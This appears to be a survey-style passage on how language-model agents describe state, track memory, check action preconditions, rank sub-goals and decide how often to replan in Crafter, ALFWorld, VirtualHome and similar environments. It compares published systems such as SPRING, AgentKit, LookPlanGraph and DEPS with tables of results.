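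One explanation is that Crafter's flat, tiled graphics look unlike the pictures these models were trained on. Paglieri and colleagues tested this by redrawing Crafter with Minecraft's three-dimensional models, which are common on the web. Scores did not improve, and some fell slightly. They also suggest that image training teaches models to describe pictures more than to act on them, and that Claude's training on operating a computer may have helped it. That fits the results, but they did not test it.

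Models don't always use the facts in their prompts. In NetHack, models died from overeating although the prompt advised against it. GPT-4o also often died from eating rotten food, though it correctly said this was dangerous when asked in a separate conversation. The best NetHack score, by OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, was about 1.6%.

Scores from different set-ups are also hard to compare. Llama 3.1 8B unlocked 25.5% of Crafter's achievements in BALROG, but only 11.4% when Yang and colleagues tested it with their own prompts.

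The gap between text and images seems to have narrowed since 2024, at least for the strongest models. When *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced some of the words in written questions with pictures of the same things, accuracy fell by 4.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the test, and by 47.4% for the much weaker InternVL2-8B. Reasoning models lost less accuracy than others, and changing the prompt did not help. However, these were single questions that did not require the models to act in an environment.

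In embodied environments, models still plan less well from images than from text. *RoboAgent* (2026) found household planning easier in ALFWorld's text version than in a visual environment. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (November 2026) gave models only images. They solved 6 of 150 episodes, while the same models had solved 27 of 45 mazes under an easier protocol. The episodes may not have been equally hard, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to images. Two newer models did better than the three earlier ones. The benchmark has no human baseline.

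### Remembering what is out of view

In Crafter, the description stops mentioning the table a few steps after the agent leaves it, so the planner can no longer check whether making a pickaxe is possible or how far away the table is. AgentKit's prompt forbids the model from planning to return to anything whose location it can't give. This prevents aimless searches, but the agent may have to build a second table.

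A program can remember where the table is with simple arithmetic. If an object is a cells east and b cells south of the agent, and the agent moves m cells east and n cells south, the object is then a − m cells east and b − n cells south. For example, a table at "2S 3E" is at "1S 3E" after the agent takes one step south. But if a cow blocks that step, the table is still at "2S 3E". The program therefore needs to know whether each move succeeded, or its recorded positions will become wrong.

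A transcript of past observations contains the same information as a description of the current state, but is harder to use. In a TextWorld task where the agent searches a house for a coin, Paglieri and colleagues saw agents return to rooms they had already explored and miss others entirely, even with 16 observations in the prompt. A list of visited rooms and untried doors would have shown the agents directly where they still had to look.

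*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) separates the form of a record (text, camera frames or structured spatial data) from how the system stores and retrieves it (for example, as a rolling transcript or as linked notes). A transcript can store observations word for word, while other designs use a "writer", a model that turns each observation into a record. A writer makes the memory shorter, but the planner then receives the writer's mistakes as facts. *MemPlan* (2026), a system for partly observed text worlds, gives its language models only the current observation and uses a remembered state to plan in PDDL. The GPT-4o planners it is compared with mostly keep the whole episode in the prompt.

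A memory also has to record how the system obtained each fact. If a Crafter description lists no cow, there is no cow in view, because the describer checked every cell. If an ALFWorld description mentions no milk, the milk may be in a closed fridge. The Crafter description makes a closed-world assumption, under which anything missing is false, while anything missing from the ALFWorld description is unknown. A prompt that doesn't make this difference clear may lead the model to conclude that there is no milk in the house.

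One remedy is to label each fact. A constructed example for the kitchen:

- Seen: the fridge is closed.
- Inferred: the milk is in the fridge, where the agent saw it 40 steps ago.
- Unknown: the contents of the cupboard.

With these labels, the check on "grab milk" fails because the fridge door is closed. The milk is probably still inside, so it makes sense to open the fridge first. If the milk isn't there, the next place to look is the cupboard, whose contents are unknown. Without labels, an old sighting looks as certain as a current one.

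### LookPlanGraph: a map that the agent has to confirm

Onishchenko, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *LookPlanGraph*, built a planner around this distinction. It starts with a map of a building in the form of a graph, a set of items joined by labelled links. The graph has four levels: the building, its rooms, the furniture and fixed appliances, and the movable objects. A link records that one thing is inside or on top of another. Since people move things after someone has drawn the map, the system proceeds as follows:

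1. It copies the map into a memory graph and marks every movable object as unseen.
2. It writes part of the memory graph into the prompt as sentences. The model gets the list of rooms, the agent's location, the contents of the current room, and everything that the agent has already found or used elsewhere. Confirmed objects appear as things the agent discovered, and unseen ones as things it remembers.
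3. The model gives a reason and picks one of nine actions. One of them, "discover objects", only gathers information.
4. A simulator checks the action against the memory graph, corrects some mistakes itself, and updates the graph.
5. After "discover objects", a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) receives a camera picture of the chosen piece of furniture. It lists what is there, and the system adds those objects to the graph and removes or replaces the unseen ones.

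The loop ends when the model outputs "done", chooses three infeasible actions in a row, or reaches a step limit. In the paper's example, the task is to make coffee. The model's memory includes a cup on the kitchen table. The model goes to the kitchen, inspects the table to confirm that the cup is still there, and then puts the cup in the coffee machine.

Onishchenko and colleagues tested the system on 50 tasks in VirtualHome and 50 in OmniGibson, the simulator used by BEHAVIOR-1K. In half the tasks, objects were not where the map placed them. SayPlan Lite, a competing method, searches the map for relevant parts, then writes a complete plan from it. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions and keeps the whole history in its prompt. The figures are success rates.

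| Planner | VirtualHome, Llama 3.2 90B | VirtualHome, GPT-4o | OmniGibson, Llama 3.2 90B | OmniGibson, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayPlan Lite | 39% | 48% | 27% | 40% |
| ReAct | 30% | 22% | 33% | 41% |
| LookPlanGraph | 60% | 52% | 35% | 42% |
| ReAct, perfect object reports | 50% | 34% | 63% | 66% |
| LookPlanGraph, perfect object reports | 92% | 86% | 74% | 71% |

When LookPlanGraph relies on its own perception, it has a solid lead only in the first column. With GPT-4o, it beats the best competing method by two tasks out of 50 in VirtualHome and by one point in OmniGibson.

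In the last row, where the simulator supplied the true contents of each inspected place, success rose by 29 to 39 points in every column, so the state description was the planner's main limitation. GPT-4o produced a completely correct list of objects and relations in 44% of VirtualHome views and 59% of OmniGibson views. It tended to undercount repeated objects, for instance reporting three apples when there were eight.

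ReAct received the same perfect reports but did worse than LookPlanGraph, especially in VirtualHome. Onishchenko and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on past actions, which led it to repeat similar steps, such as searching one drawer after another. A compact description of the current state may well be easier to plan from than a long history. But LookPlanGraph also has the simulator that corrects its actions, which could account for much of the difference. In a separate test on 29 office tasks, switching off that correction cut success from 62% to 24%.

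The graph matters less when nothing has moved. With accurate maps, LookPlanGraph scored 62% on office tasks, 60% on BEHAVIOR-1K tasks and 87% on VirtualHome tasks, while the best competing method on each scored 53%, 61% and 89%.

Onishchenko and colleagues also tested the system in a real office with 7 rooms, 75 pieces of furniture and 130 objects, where GPT-4o completed 12 of 15 tasks (80%). In one task, the system had to help a colleague pack his backpack to go home, but none of the relevant items were on the initial map. It searched likely places, found a cup, a notebook and a mouse, packed them and closed the bag. A person carried out every action and took the pictures, so the success rate doesn't reflect errors a robot might have made, such as dropping objects or bumping into things.

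The model repeatedly misused the "discover" action, applying it to objects it already knew about or to a whole room, which the system doesn't allow. When asked to clean the coffee room after a party, it also treated a reusable metal cup like the disposable paper ones. Onishchenko and colleagues class this as a gap in the model's everyday knowledge, though a description that marked each cup as disposable or reusable would probably have prevented it.

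### What descriptions cost

A longer description uses more tokens and may distract the model. One sign of this is that adding an image in BALROG lowered several scores, even though the image contained nothing false. Tests of longer text are less clear. On the 29 office tasks, giving the model LookPlanGraph's entire graph raised success from 62% to 65%, a difference of about one task, and doubled the tokens per action from 1,989 to 4,044. On the VirtualHome tasks, which have almost 200 objects per home, Onishchenko and colleagues report that planners given the full graph struggled to pick out the relevant items. Format matters too. Writing the same graph as JSON, a data format with many brackets and repeated labels, instead of sentences used 30% more tokens and lowered success to 55%.

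Stale facts are worse than missing ones when a planner treats them as certain. In simulated homes where objects had moved, no planner working from the old map succeeded on more than 50% of tasks. Deleting old facts may also hurt, since LookPlanGraph's success on the office tasks fell from 62% to 51% without its remembered object positions. But that test used accurate maps, so it shows that correct memories help, not how much harm wrong ones do when the prompt labels them as unconfirmed.

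A hand-built describer can also give the planner information that a real agent would have to get for itself. SPRING's describer relies on Crafter drawing every tree from the same stored picture, whereas real trees vary in appearance, and Wu and colleagues name object recognition as a primary limitation of their approach. Even LookPlanGraph's vision model gets a list of the object names that might appear in the scene.

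RoboAgent normally works from camera images. To run in ALFWorld's text-based household environment, it takes its list of places to search from the opening observation, which names every container and surface in the room. It checks whether an object is in view by searching for the object's name in a list. In LoTa-WAH, another text-based household environment, the agent gets no new observations after it acts, so this check always returns "the target object is found".

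## Stating the actions and their requirements

A planner checks a precondition by comparing the state description with what the action requires. It can infer the requirements from the action's name or read them in the prompt. Alternatively, the environment can remove every action that wouldn't work before giving the planner the list.

### One action written four ways

Take Crafter's Place Table, for an agent that holds one wood and faces a patch of grass.

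| Format | What the prompt contains | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | Place Table | That a table takes wood, how much, and where it can stand |
| Name with a loose requirement | Place Table: wood in inventory | How much wood, and where the table can stand |
| Name with the exact requirement | Place Table: two wood in inventory; facing empty grass, sand or path | Whether the current state meets the requirement |
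| Fresh list at each step | Place Table is missing, because one wood is too little | Which of the remaining actions is most useful |

The second row is the wording in AgentKit's manual, and the third follows the game's code.

A name alone is more informative for some actions than others. A model can guess at the ingredients of Make Wood Pickaxe from its name, but it can infer almost nothing from the name Do, which covers chopping, mining, drinking, eating and fighting.

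In a text game, the engine can compute a fresh list of allowed actions. In AgentKit, Wu and colleagues have the model do this instead. For each of the 17 actions, the model writes down the requirements, anything in the observation that might block the action, and whether the action is allowed. A later prompt then has the model weigh only the allowed actions. Any error in the rules carries over to the list.

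### SPRING's rules text, whole and cut down

SPRING gets its rules by having a language model read the source text of Hafner's paper one paragraph at a time. The model answers two yes-or-no questions about each paragraph to decide whether it matters for playing. For each relevant paragraph, it answers four more questions, about helpful information, objects to seek or avoid, objectives and their requirements, and actions and their requirements. It then removes duplicates, and the program joins the answers into one text.

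Wu and colleagues cut this text down to test how much it contributes. They kept the same nine questions and the same model, GPT-4, and ran each condition for five games.

| Rules in the prompt | Reward | Deepest achievement level (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Full rules text | 12.3 ± 0.7 | 6 |
| Full text with one requirement deleted | 9.4 ± 1.8 | 4 |
| Actions and their requirements only | 8.2 ± 0.2 | 4 |
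| No rules | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 1 |

Without the rules, GPT-4 earned 0.5, less than the 2.1 that random play earns. Crafter came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have read about the game. But the rules text includes the action list, as the answer to the fourth question, so this condition appears to have removed the names of the actions as well as their requirements. SPRING also converts any answer that matches no action into Do, which may account for some of the poor result. No condition gave GPT-4 only the action names, so the tests can't show how much of the rise from 0.5 to 8.2 came from the requirements.

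The list of actions and requirements was enough for two-thirds of the full reward, about as much as the trained agent DreamerV2 earns. The other answers, which cover objectives, dangers and general advice, added about four points.

The deletion test is the most interesting of the four because it removed so little. Wu and colleagues took out the two lines that listed a nearby table as a requirement for the wood pickaxe, which eleven later achievements depend on. The reward fell by 2.9, which is unlikely to be chance even with five games (Welch's t-test, p ≈ 0.02). But the difference between 9.4 and 8.2 could be chance.

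GPT-4 partly made up for the missing lines. It tried to make the pickaxe without a table and failed, then decided to make a wood sword first, for safety. After more failed attempts, it guessed that the pickaxe needed a table too, and made one. The text presumably still gave the table as a requirement for the sword, which would have been a strong hint. SPRING has no memory to record this discovery, but a player needs to make a wood pickaxe only once, so the lost points came from the delay.

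### Why SPRING never placed a stone

SPRING never placed a stone, although doing so is one of the 22 achievements and earns the same point as collecting a diamond. Wu and colleagues say that random exploration reaches this achievement easily. They attribute SPRING's failure to Hafner's paper, which doesn't describe placing stones as useful to the player. The agent had Place Stone among its 17 actions but no reason to choose it.

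A planner needs to know what an action is for as well as when it can work. AgentKit's manual explains this by listing all 22 achievements with the achievements each depends on, and by listing desired interactions, which include placing stones, blocking arrows with them and building bridges across lakes. An action list could give this information more compactly by stating each action's effect next to its requirement.

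### The rules text against Crafter's code

The Crafter code (Hafner, 2021) includes a short file with the exact rules, so anyone can check the manual against it line by line.

| Action | AgentKit's manual | Crafter's code |
|---|---|---|
| Place Table | Wood in inventory | 2 wood; facing empty grass, sand or path |
| Place Furnace | Stone in inventory | 4 stones; facing empty grass, sand or path |
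| Place Stone | Stone in inventory | 1 stone; facing empty grass, sand, path, water or lava |
| Place Plant | Sapling in inventory | 1 sapling; facing empty grass |
| Make Wood Pickaxe | Nearby table; wood in inventory | 1 wood; table within one cell |
| Make Iron Pickaxe | Nearby table and furnace; wood, coal and iron in inventory | 1 of each; table and furnace both within one cell |
| Do | Facing a creature or material, with the necessary tool | Wood and water need no tool; stone and coal need a wood pickaxe, iron a stone one, diamond an iron one |
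| Move | Flat ground in that direction | Grass, sand, path or lava, and nothing in the way; lava kills |

Most of the gaps are missing numbers and missing conditions on the cell in front of the agent. The numbers matter for planning ahead as well as for checking a single action. One table and all six tools take eight wood, and the agent can carry nine, so a planner could gather all the wood in one go if it knew the amounts and not just "wood in inventory".

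When the agent tries to make something, the game's code counts a table as "nearby" only if it is in the three-by-three block of cells centred on the agent. A table touching the agent diagonally therefore counts, but a table two cells to the east does not. The word "nearby" in the manual could mean anything from touching to somewhere on the screen, and in the example from the previous sections, GPT-4 treated a table five steps away as nearby. SPRING's state descriptions make the range harder to judge because they count steps, so a table touching the agent diagonally and a table two cells to the east both appear as "2 steps" away. It would be safer to write the requirement in the terms the description uses, for example "table at most one cell north or south and at most one cell east or west".

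The manual also contains false statements, including that health recovers independently of food and water. In the code, health recovers only while food, drink and energy are all above zero (energy may be at zero during sleep), and once the agent runs out of one of them it loses a health point about every 16 steps. The manual describes the world as infinitely large, though the map is 64 by 64 cells, and lists spiders among the things to avoid, though the game has none. It omits lava, which kills the agent instantly.

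### Rules that AgentKit's agent discovered

AgentKit's agent can fill some of these gaps itself. Whenever it needs a new sub-goal, one prompt has the model compare that sub-goal with the manual and list any missing information, especially numbers. The agent learned how much wood a table requires this way. Two steps before its failed attempt to make a table with one wood, it had listed the amount as unknown because the manual didn't give it. After the attempt, it compared the new observation with the expected result, identified "insufficient wood" as the most likely cause of the failure, and later stored the correct amount for future use.

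The agent had identified the gap in the manual before acting, so it had an explanation when the action failed. A model that treats the manual as complete first has to question its observation or its position.

The model has to confirm that a finding is precise, will stay true, is missing from the manual and is not speculation before storing it. Errors still got through. Wu and colleagues published one agent's store of about 40 facts and flagged one mistake in it, that a stone pickaxe takes three stones when it takes one. They did not flag a second mistake, which can be found by checking Hafner's code. According to the store, the agent makes a wood sword by using Do near a table, but the game has a separate action for that, and Do has no effect on a table.

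A requirement that is set too high is harder to discover than one that is set too low. An agent that believes a table takes one wood will try to build one, fail and look for a reason. If it believes a stone pickaxe takes three stones, it will collect three, succeed and take this as confirmation, and the only sign of the error will be the two stones left over. AgentKit's prompts ask for exact changes in the inventory, so the agent probably had this evidence, but it had no reason to question a rule that worked.

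The store also has gaps. It records three times that moving uses no energy and has three entries about placing a furnace, but it omits the fact that a furnace requires four stones. The agent looks for missing information only when its current sub-goal requires it, so what it stores depends on what it happened to attempt.

For a fixed game like Crafter, copying the rule file into the prompt would be simpler and more accurate than having an agent rediscover the rules. Discovery is most useful in environments whose rules nobody has written down.

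### Models that write the preconditions themselves

If a prompt leaves a requirement vague, the model fills it in, sometimes inconsistently. The manual's requirement for Do includes having the "necessary tool", without naming it. In the published SPRING game, GPT-4 first accepted bare hands for chopping a tree. At the second step it required a wood pickaxe, and at the third it noticed that making a wood pickaxe takes wood and suggested using hands after all. At the fourth it gave no tool requirement, which matches the game's code. The mistake had no effect because the agent was still walking towards the tree, but an agent already in front of the tree might have refused the one action that could get it started.

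Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, tried to get this knowledge out of models more systematically. They argue that GPT-4 already knows the preconditions and effects of everyday actions but doesn't reliably apply them when it writes a plan. They therefore separated the two jobs, as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes cooking plans, then the preconditions and effects of each step. Further prompts rewrite or remove steps that don't connect with the others. This produced over 2,000 plans of about 20 steps each.
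2. One language model trains on this material to output an action's preconditions, and a second one to output its effects.
3. To decide whether an action is possible, GPT-4 compares the predicted preconditions with a description of the current state. All of them must hold.
4. To predict the next state, GPT-4 adds the effects to the description and deletes whatever contradicts them.

The second step predicts an action's preconditions, and the third checks whether they currently hold. Because these steps are separate, a person can read the predicted preconditions and see which step went wrong.

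Xie and colleagues conclude from studies with human participants that the preconditions and effects match people's understanding of the world. To check the training material, for example, they had five people judge whether the preconditions and effects of each of 30 actions were reasonable, and took the majority judgment. This method is better at catching false preconditions than missing ones. Someone who reads that slicing an onion requires an onion and a knife will probably call that reasonable, without noticing that the chopping board is missing. *Embodied Agent Interface* uses a stricter test, which compares model-written rules with a simulator's own.

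Xie and colleagues' prompt design may also encourage omissions. They wanted each step's preconditions to be effects of other steps, so the prompts favour requirements that an earlier step brings about, such as "the onion is chopped". Requirements that usually hold from the start, such as a working stove or a free hand, are more likely to be left out. This will rarely matter in a kitchen that is set up properly, but the model has the least information about requirements that people take for granted, which manuals also tend to omit.

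### ALFWorld with and without the list

The effect of a fresh list of actions is easiest to see in ALFWorld, because its engine can supply one at every step. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with and without this list. The paper mainly studies a training method meant to improve a model's actions by teaching it to predict what it will observe after an action.

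With the list, the prompt contains every action that would work at that moment. Without it, the prompt contains eleven templates, such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)", with short explanations but no preconditions. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, made 64 attempts at each task, with up to 30 steps per attempt. A step counts as failed if the environment carried out no action, because the answer was malformed, the environment didn't recognise it, or a precondition didn't hold.

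| Model | Success with list | Success without list | Failed steps with list | Failed steps without list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.48% | 0.02% | 63.28% | 98.38% |
| Rewarded for predicting the true observation | 37.30% | 8.95% | 19.35% | 65.32% |
| Rewarded for predicting an unrelated observation | 34.55% | 14.52% | 14.27% | 49.61% |
| Rewarded by coin flip | 30.41% | 14.34% | 19.50% | 55.73% |

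A task counted as solved if any of the 64 attempts worked. By this measure, the untrained model solved 1.09% of tasks without the list and 56.20% with it.

The list gives the model the exact wording of each action, including the numbers that ALFWorld attaches to objects, as in "heat apple 1 with microwave 1". It also removes the need to check preconditions and shows facts about the current state. If "take milk 1 from fridge 1" is on the list, the agent must be at the fridge, the door must be open and the milk must be inside, so a model that has lost track of all three can still choose the right action. The untrained model's reasoning also mentioned an object it had already seen in 45.6% of steps with the list, but in only 7.5% without it.

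The list can also correct a model's wrong assumptions about how the environment works. In an example from Che and colleagues, the agent has to heat an apple and is holding it in front of an open microwave. The model reasons that heating it won't work because the apple isn't inside the microwave. It considers the stove, then tries the microwave anyway, and the action succeeds. A real microwave would need the apple inside, but in ALFWorld the agent only has to hold it in front of the microwave. The template "heat (object) with (receptacle)" doesn't show this, but a list of valid actions that included "heat apple 1 with microwave 1" would show that the action is possible.

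The untrained model failed in 63% of its steps even though the prompt listed every action it needed to copy. Forcing the model to answer from the list takes a separate mechanism that acts while the model writes.

Scores with and without the list of actions can't be compared, because they measure different abilities. With the list, the model has to choose well among actions that all work. Without it, the model also has to remember where things are, check preconditions and phrase the command correctly, and a weakness in any of these can lower the score to nearly zero. No fixed factor converts one score to the other, since rewarding true predictions roughly tripled success with the list and multiplied it by several hundred without it.

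Removing the list even changes the ranking of methods. Of the three trained models, the one rewarded for true predictions came first with the list but last without it, behind one trained on coin flips. Someone who saw only the results with the list could reasonably conclude that accurate predictions help an agent act, while the results without it could suggest the opposite.

Che and colleagues' comparison does not show which kind of help matters most, because the list provides every kind at once. A prompt listing every action for every known object, whether or not it would currently work, would supply the wording without the precondition checks, but they did not test one. Qwen2.5-7B is also a small model from 2024. Stronger models probably lose much less without the list, because they are better at following a command format and tracking what they have seen, so the size of the gap is weak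 evidence about current frontier models. Comparing ALFWorld scores from two papers still requires first checking which list each model received.

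## Setting sub-goals and ranking candidate actions

Most actions in a game like Crafter achieve nothing on their own. Four steps towards a table, for example, earn no points and are useful only if the agent crafts something when it arrives. A planner therefore sets a sub-goal and chooses actions that lead to it. This doesn't make planning easy, because splitting a task into sub-goals is about as hard for models as listing the actions outright. But a well-worded sub-goal lets the planner measure its progress.

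### Sub-goals the agent can finish

"Hold two wood" is a better sub-goal than "get resources" because it is complete when the inventory shows two wood. The agent can reach it with listed actions (moving and Do), and two wood is the amount it needs for a table. With "get resources", a sapling counts as much as a log, and no observation can show that the agent has finished.

In AgentKit, the model first names a broad challenge, then lists three more specific sub-goals that it can carry out with the game's actions. For each sub-goal, it writes a sentence on how to measure completion, including numbers. In a game that Wu and colleagues describe, the challenge was "Resource Collection" and the sub-goal was "Move toward tree", which the model marked complete at step 6.

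A completion test can't be more accurate than the rules it relies on, and AgentKit's manual omits quantities such as the two wood needed to make a table.

*Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) includes the quantities of materials in the plan. In its system, DEPS, a language model plans for an agent in Minecraft, and a separately trained controller carries out each sub-goal. The plan is a short program in which every step lists the product, the materials and the tool. In the prompt's example, the plan for a wooden axe is to mine 3 logs, turn them into 12 planks, and use 2 planks for sticks, 4 for a crafting table and 3 for the axe. This takes 9 planks, and two logs would give only 8, so an agent told to "get some wood" could end up one plank short at the last step.

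A program can run the completion test if the state description has a fixed format. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* describes SGA-ACR, a system in which language models plan for a trained Crafter agent. Its checker compares each observation with the previous one and lists what appeared, disappeared or changed in number. The checker counts a sub-goal as achieved when this list matches the sub-goal's expected effects.

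This check needs no model call, but someone has to choose the effects carefully. A table can appear because the agent built one or because it walked within sight of one, and only the drop in wood distinguishes the two. Defeating a zombie adds nothing to the inventory, so the check might not distinguish it from a zombie wandering out of view.

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, point out that a broad plan gives less guidance than a detailed one but stays valid for longer. If a cow blocks the path, for example, an agent can keep the sub-goal "hold two wood" but would need to replace "move west three times, then Do".

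### Three ways to rank sub-goals

SPRING uses the simplest method, in which the model gives each sub-goal a priority out of five based on danger, distance and usefulness. The model decides how much each factor counts.

In AgentKit, the model names three challenges and scores each out of five, separately for urgency and convenience. It then picks one based on both scores and the overall aim of the game. The prompt has no formula for combining them.

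DEPS uses a trained predictor instead of a score from the language model. Given the current screen and a sub-goal, a neural network estimates how many time steps the agent will need to finish it. Wang and colleagues trained the network on recordings of agents completing these sub-goals. The selector then gives sub-goal g the probability

f(g) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))

where μ(g, s) is the predicted number of steps from state s, and the sum covers all the sub-goals that the agent could start now. If one sub-goal needs 10 steps and another needs 12, the nearer one gets a probability of 88%.

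The selector handles two kinds of choice. In the first, any one of several sub-goals will do. An agent that needs meat can kill a sheep, a cow or a pig, and it takes the sheep if it meets the sheep first. An agent that needs logs in a savanna chooses acacia, the only tree that grows there. In the second, the agent needs everything on the list but can collect it in any order. If it needs coal and iron ore and finds the iron first, it mines the iron first. The agent may fail if it chooses the wrong order, since a nearby sheep may be gone by the time it returns from a distant forest.

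Wang and colleagues considered a simpler selector that would measure how well the current picture matches the text of each sub-goal. They rejected it because an oak tree straight ahead matches "chop a tree" well even when a canyon is in the way. The predicted number of steps accounts for the canyon if the recordings include similar obstacles.

On 71 Minecraft tasks, DEPS had nearly twice the overall success rate of other language-model planners using the same controller. DEPS also revises failed plans, so this result doesn't measure the effect of its selector alone.

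The three methods give different answers in the constructed Crafter example. The agent has one wood and 4/9 health, and it stands next to a tree, with a table five steps east and a zombie three steps north. The urgency and convenience scores below are also constructed, as plausible answers from a model.

| Sub-goal | Priority | Urgency | Convenience | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wood pickaxe | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
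| No zombie in view for three steps running | 4 | 5 | 4 | At least 3 |
| Hold two wood | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Ranking by priority alone puts the pickaxe first because it unlocks the most achievements. When the planner includes urgency and convenience, escaping the zombie ranks first whether the planner adds or multiplies the scores. Second place goes to the wood if the planner adds them and to the pickaxe if it multiplies them.

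The disagreement does not affect the first move, since going east suits both sub-goals. But if the table were five steps north, behind the zombie, following the pickaxe sub-goal would send a weak agent straight at the zombie. A careful model might then lower the pickaxe's priority, but SPRING's question does not require it to consider the danger separately.

Ranking by steps needed puts the wood first of the three. The wood is more important than it looks, because the pickaxe will use up the agent's only wood and a wood sword needs another. Unless there is a tree closer to the table, one more Do now saves a round trip of eight moves later. But the step count doesn't reflect the danger from the zombie, so a planner that ranked only by steps would need a separate rule for danger.

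Wu and colleagues did not compare their two scores with a single score, so the case for separating them rests on examples like this. Two scores at least make it easier for a reader of the transcript to see why the agent ran away.

A planner can rank goals without calling a language model each time. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a model write a reusable function that takes the state of a Crafter game and returns several goals with weights adding up to 1. The system adjusts the weights as the agent unlocks achievements. This suits a trained agent that plays millions of steps, because calling the model at every step would take far too much compute.

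### Checking before or after ranking

Actions that look useful are often ones the agent cannot execute. Under Crafter's rules, the agent in the example can execute four of the 17 actions: Move East, Do, Sleep and doing nothing. Whether it can move north or south depends on cells that the description leaves out. The other eleven actions will fail, including all six Make actions and all four Place actions, which a model reasoning about achievements is likely to shortlist. A shortlist of Make Wood Pickaxe, Make Wood Sword, Place Table, Place Plant and Make Stone Pickaxe would look sensible, but the agent could execute none of these actions.

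Checking every action first avoids this but takes more work. AgentKit's check has the model fill in six entries for each action, or 102 for Crafter's 17 actions, while SPRING uses five short checks.

When the list is short, as in Crafter, checking every action first is probably worth the tokens. VirtualHome has tens of thousands of possible steps, too many to check them all, so the planner has to narrow the list by sub-goal first and then check the remaining steps.

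Restricting an agent to actions relevant to its sub-goal can block actions it needs. Qi and colleagues have a model mark which actions are relevant to each goal and block the rest. If the model marked only Make Wood Pickaxe as relevant to getting a pickaxe, an agent five steps from the table couldn't walk there to make one. Perhaps for this reason, they relax the blocking for most of training. It starts switched off, tightens until 40% of the way through, then loosens, and has no effect in the last fifth.

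### A whole plan or one action at a time

Writing the whole plan at once takes one model call, while choosing one action at a time takes a call for each action. *VESTABENCH* (Sadhu, Chen and Pesaranghader, 2025) compared the two methods on 150 household tasks, 100 in VirtualHome and 50 from BEHAVIOR. The tasks have safety conditions, such as switching the toaster off after use, and 30 of the VirtualHome tasks are harmful requests that the agent should refuse. In the one-go condition, the model writes the full plan and the simulator then runs it. In the stepwise condition, the simulator returns an observation after each action. The last column adds written reasoning before each action (ReAct).

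| Model and setting | One-go plans that ran | One-go success | Stepwise success | Stepwise success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, VirtualHome | 13% | 10% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, BEHAVIOR | 42% | 32% | 60% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, VirtualHome | 11% | 9% | 41% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, BEHAVIOR | 32% | 22% | 34% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, VirtualHome | 24% | 23% | 47% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, BEHAVIOR | 50% | 50% | 62% | 78% |

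Stepwise planning outperformed one-go planning in every comparison, by 12 to 32 points even without written reasoning. Most one-go plans failed because a step couldn't run. When GPT-4.1's one-go plans ran, they almost always succeeded (23 out of 24 in VirtualHome and all 25 in BEHAVIOR). A single bad step gives a one-go plan a score of zero, whereas a stepwise planner can try another action after one fails. The prompts already described the objects and their initial states, so finding hidden objects probably explains little of the gap. Recovering from mistakes is a likelier explanation.

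The gap may be smaller for models that reason at length. In 2024, most of o1-preview's complete plans ran in the BEHAVIOR simulator that Li, Zhao and colleagues had built. Sadhu and colleagues used the same simulator, but on different tasks, so this is only suggestive.

Stepwise planning helped less with safety. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded at 42 VirtualHome tasks this way, but only 24 of those successes were safe. Letting a model review a failed attempt and start again helped more in BEHAVIOR, where GPT-4.1-mini with written reasoning rose from 60% to 84% after three rounds of review, than in VirtualHome, where it rose from 47% to 56%. Each round requires another attempt at the task, which a real robot may not get if, for example, it has already broken a glass.

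### Planning every few steps

A middle course between these two is for the agent to write a plan, follow it for a while and then write a new one. Paglieri and colleagues tested this in Crafter with Llama 3.3 70B, over 100 games for each setting. The model chose one action per step in every setting, but it wrote plans either never, at every step, or every few steps. They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to plan.

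| Model | When it writes a plan | Reward (maximum 1) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and performed worse. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to instability, meaning that frequent replanning makes the agent keep switching plans. Some direct evidence comes from a second environment, a maze-like graph that the agent sees only in part. The agent that planned at every step was the most likely to go straight back to the place it had just left, though agents that never planned also backtracked a lot.

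Planning every four steps helps slightly. It scores 0.036 higher than never planning, or about 0.8 of an achievement if the maximum score corresponds to all 22, but uses about twenty times the tokens.

The best frequency also depends on the model. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B did much worse in Crafter the more often it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the graph task when it planned once or not at all, perhaps because the task was too easy to need a plan. It did poorly in Crafter when it planned constantly, partly because it sometimes confused the required plan markers with those it uses for its own reasoning. Planning every four steps is therefore only a setting to test.

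*Bayesian Language Decision* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a few plans per task can be enough if another model handles the steps in between. It paired a GPT-6 model, which describes a desired future state, with a small, fast model that scores every available action at every step. In ALFWorld, the planner ran at most four times in 50 steps, after 8, 18, 29 and 39 actions. Success rose from 24.6% to 80.6% for one fast model, Kev, and from 35.1% to 70.1% for another, d3.

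Those baselines had neither plans nor any memory of earlier steps, so some of the gain comes from memory. Huang and colleagues tested memory alone in three other games, and it explained much of the improvement in one of them, BabyAI. Adding the planner's goals to the same prompt raised success further in all six comparisons, by as much as 22 points in Baba Is AI.

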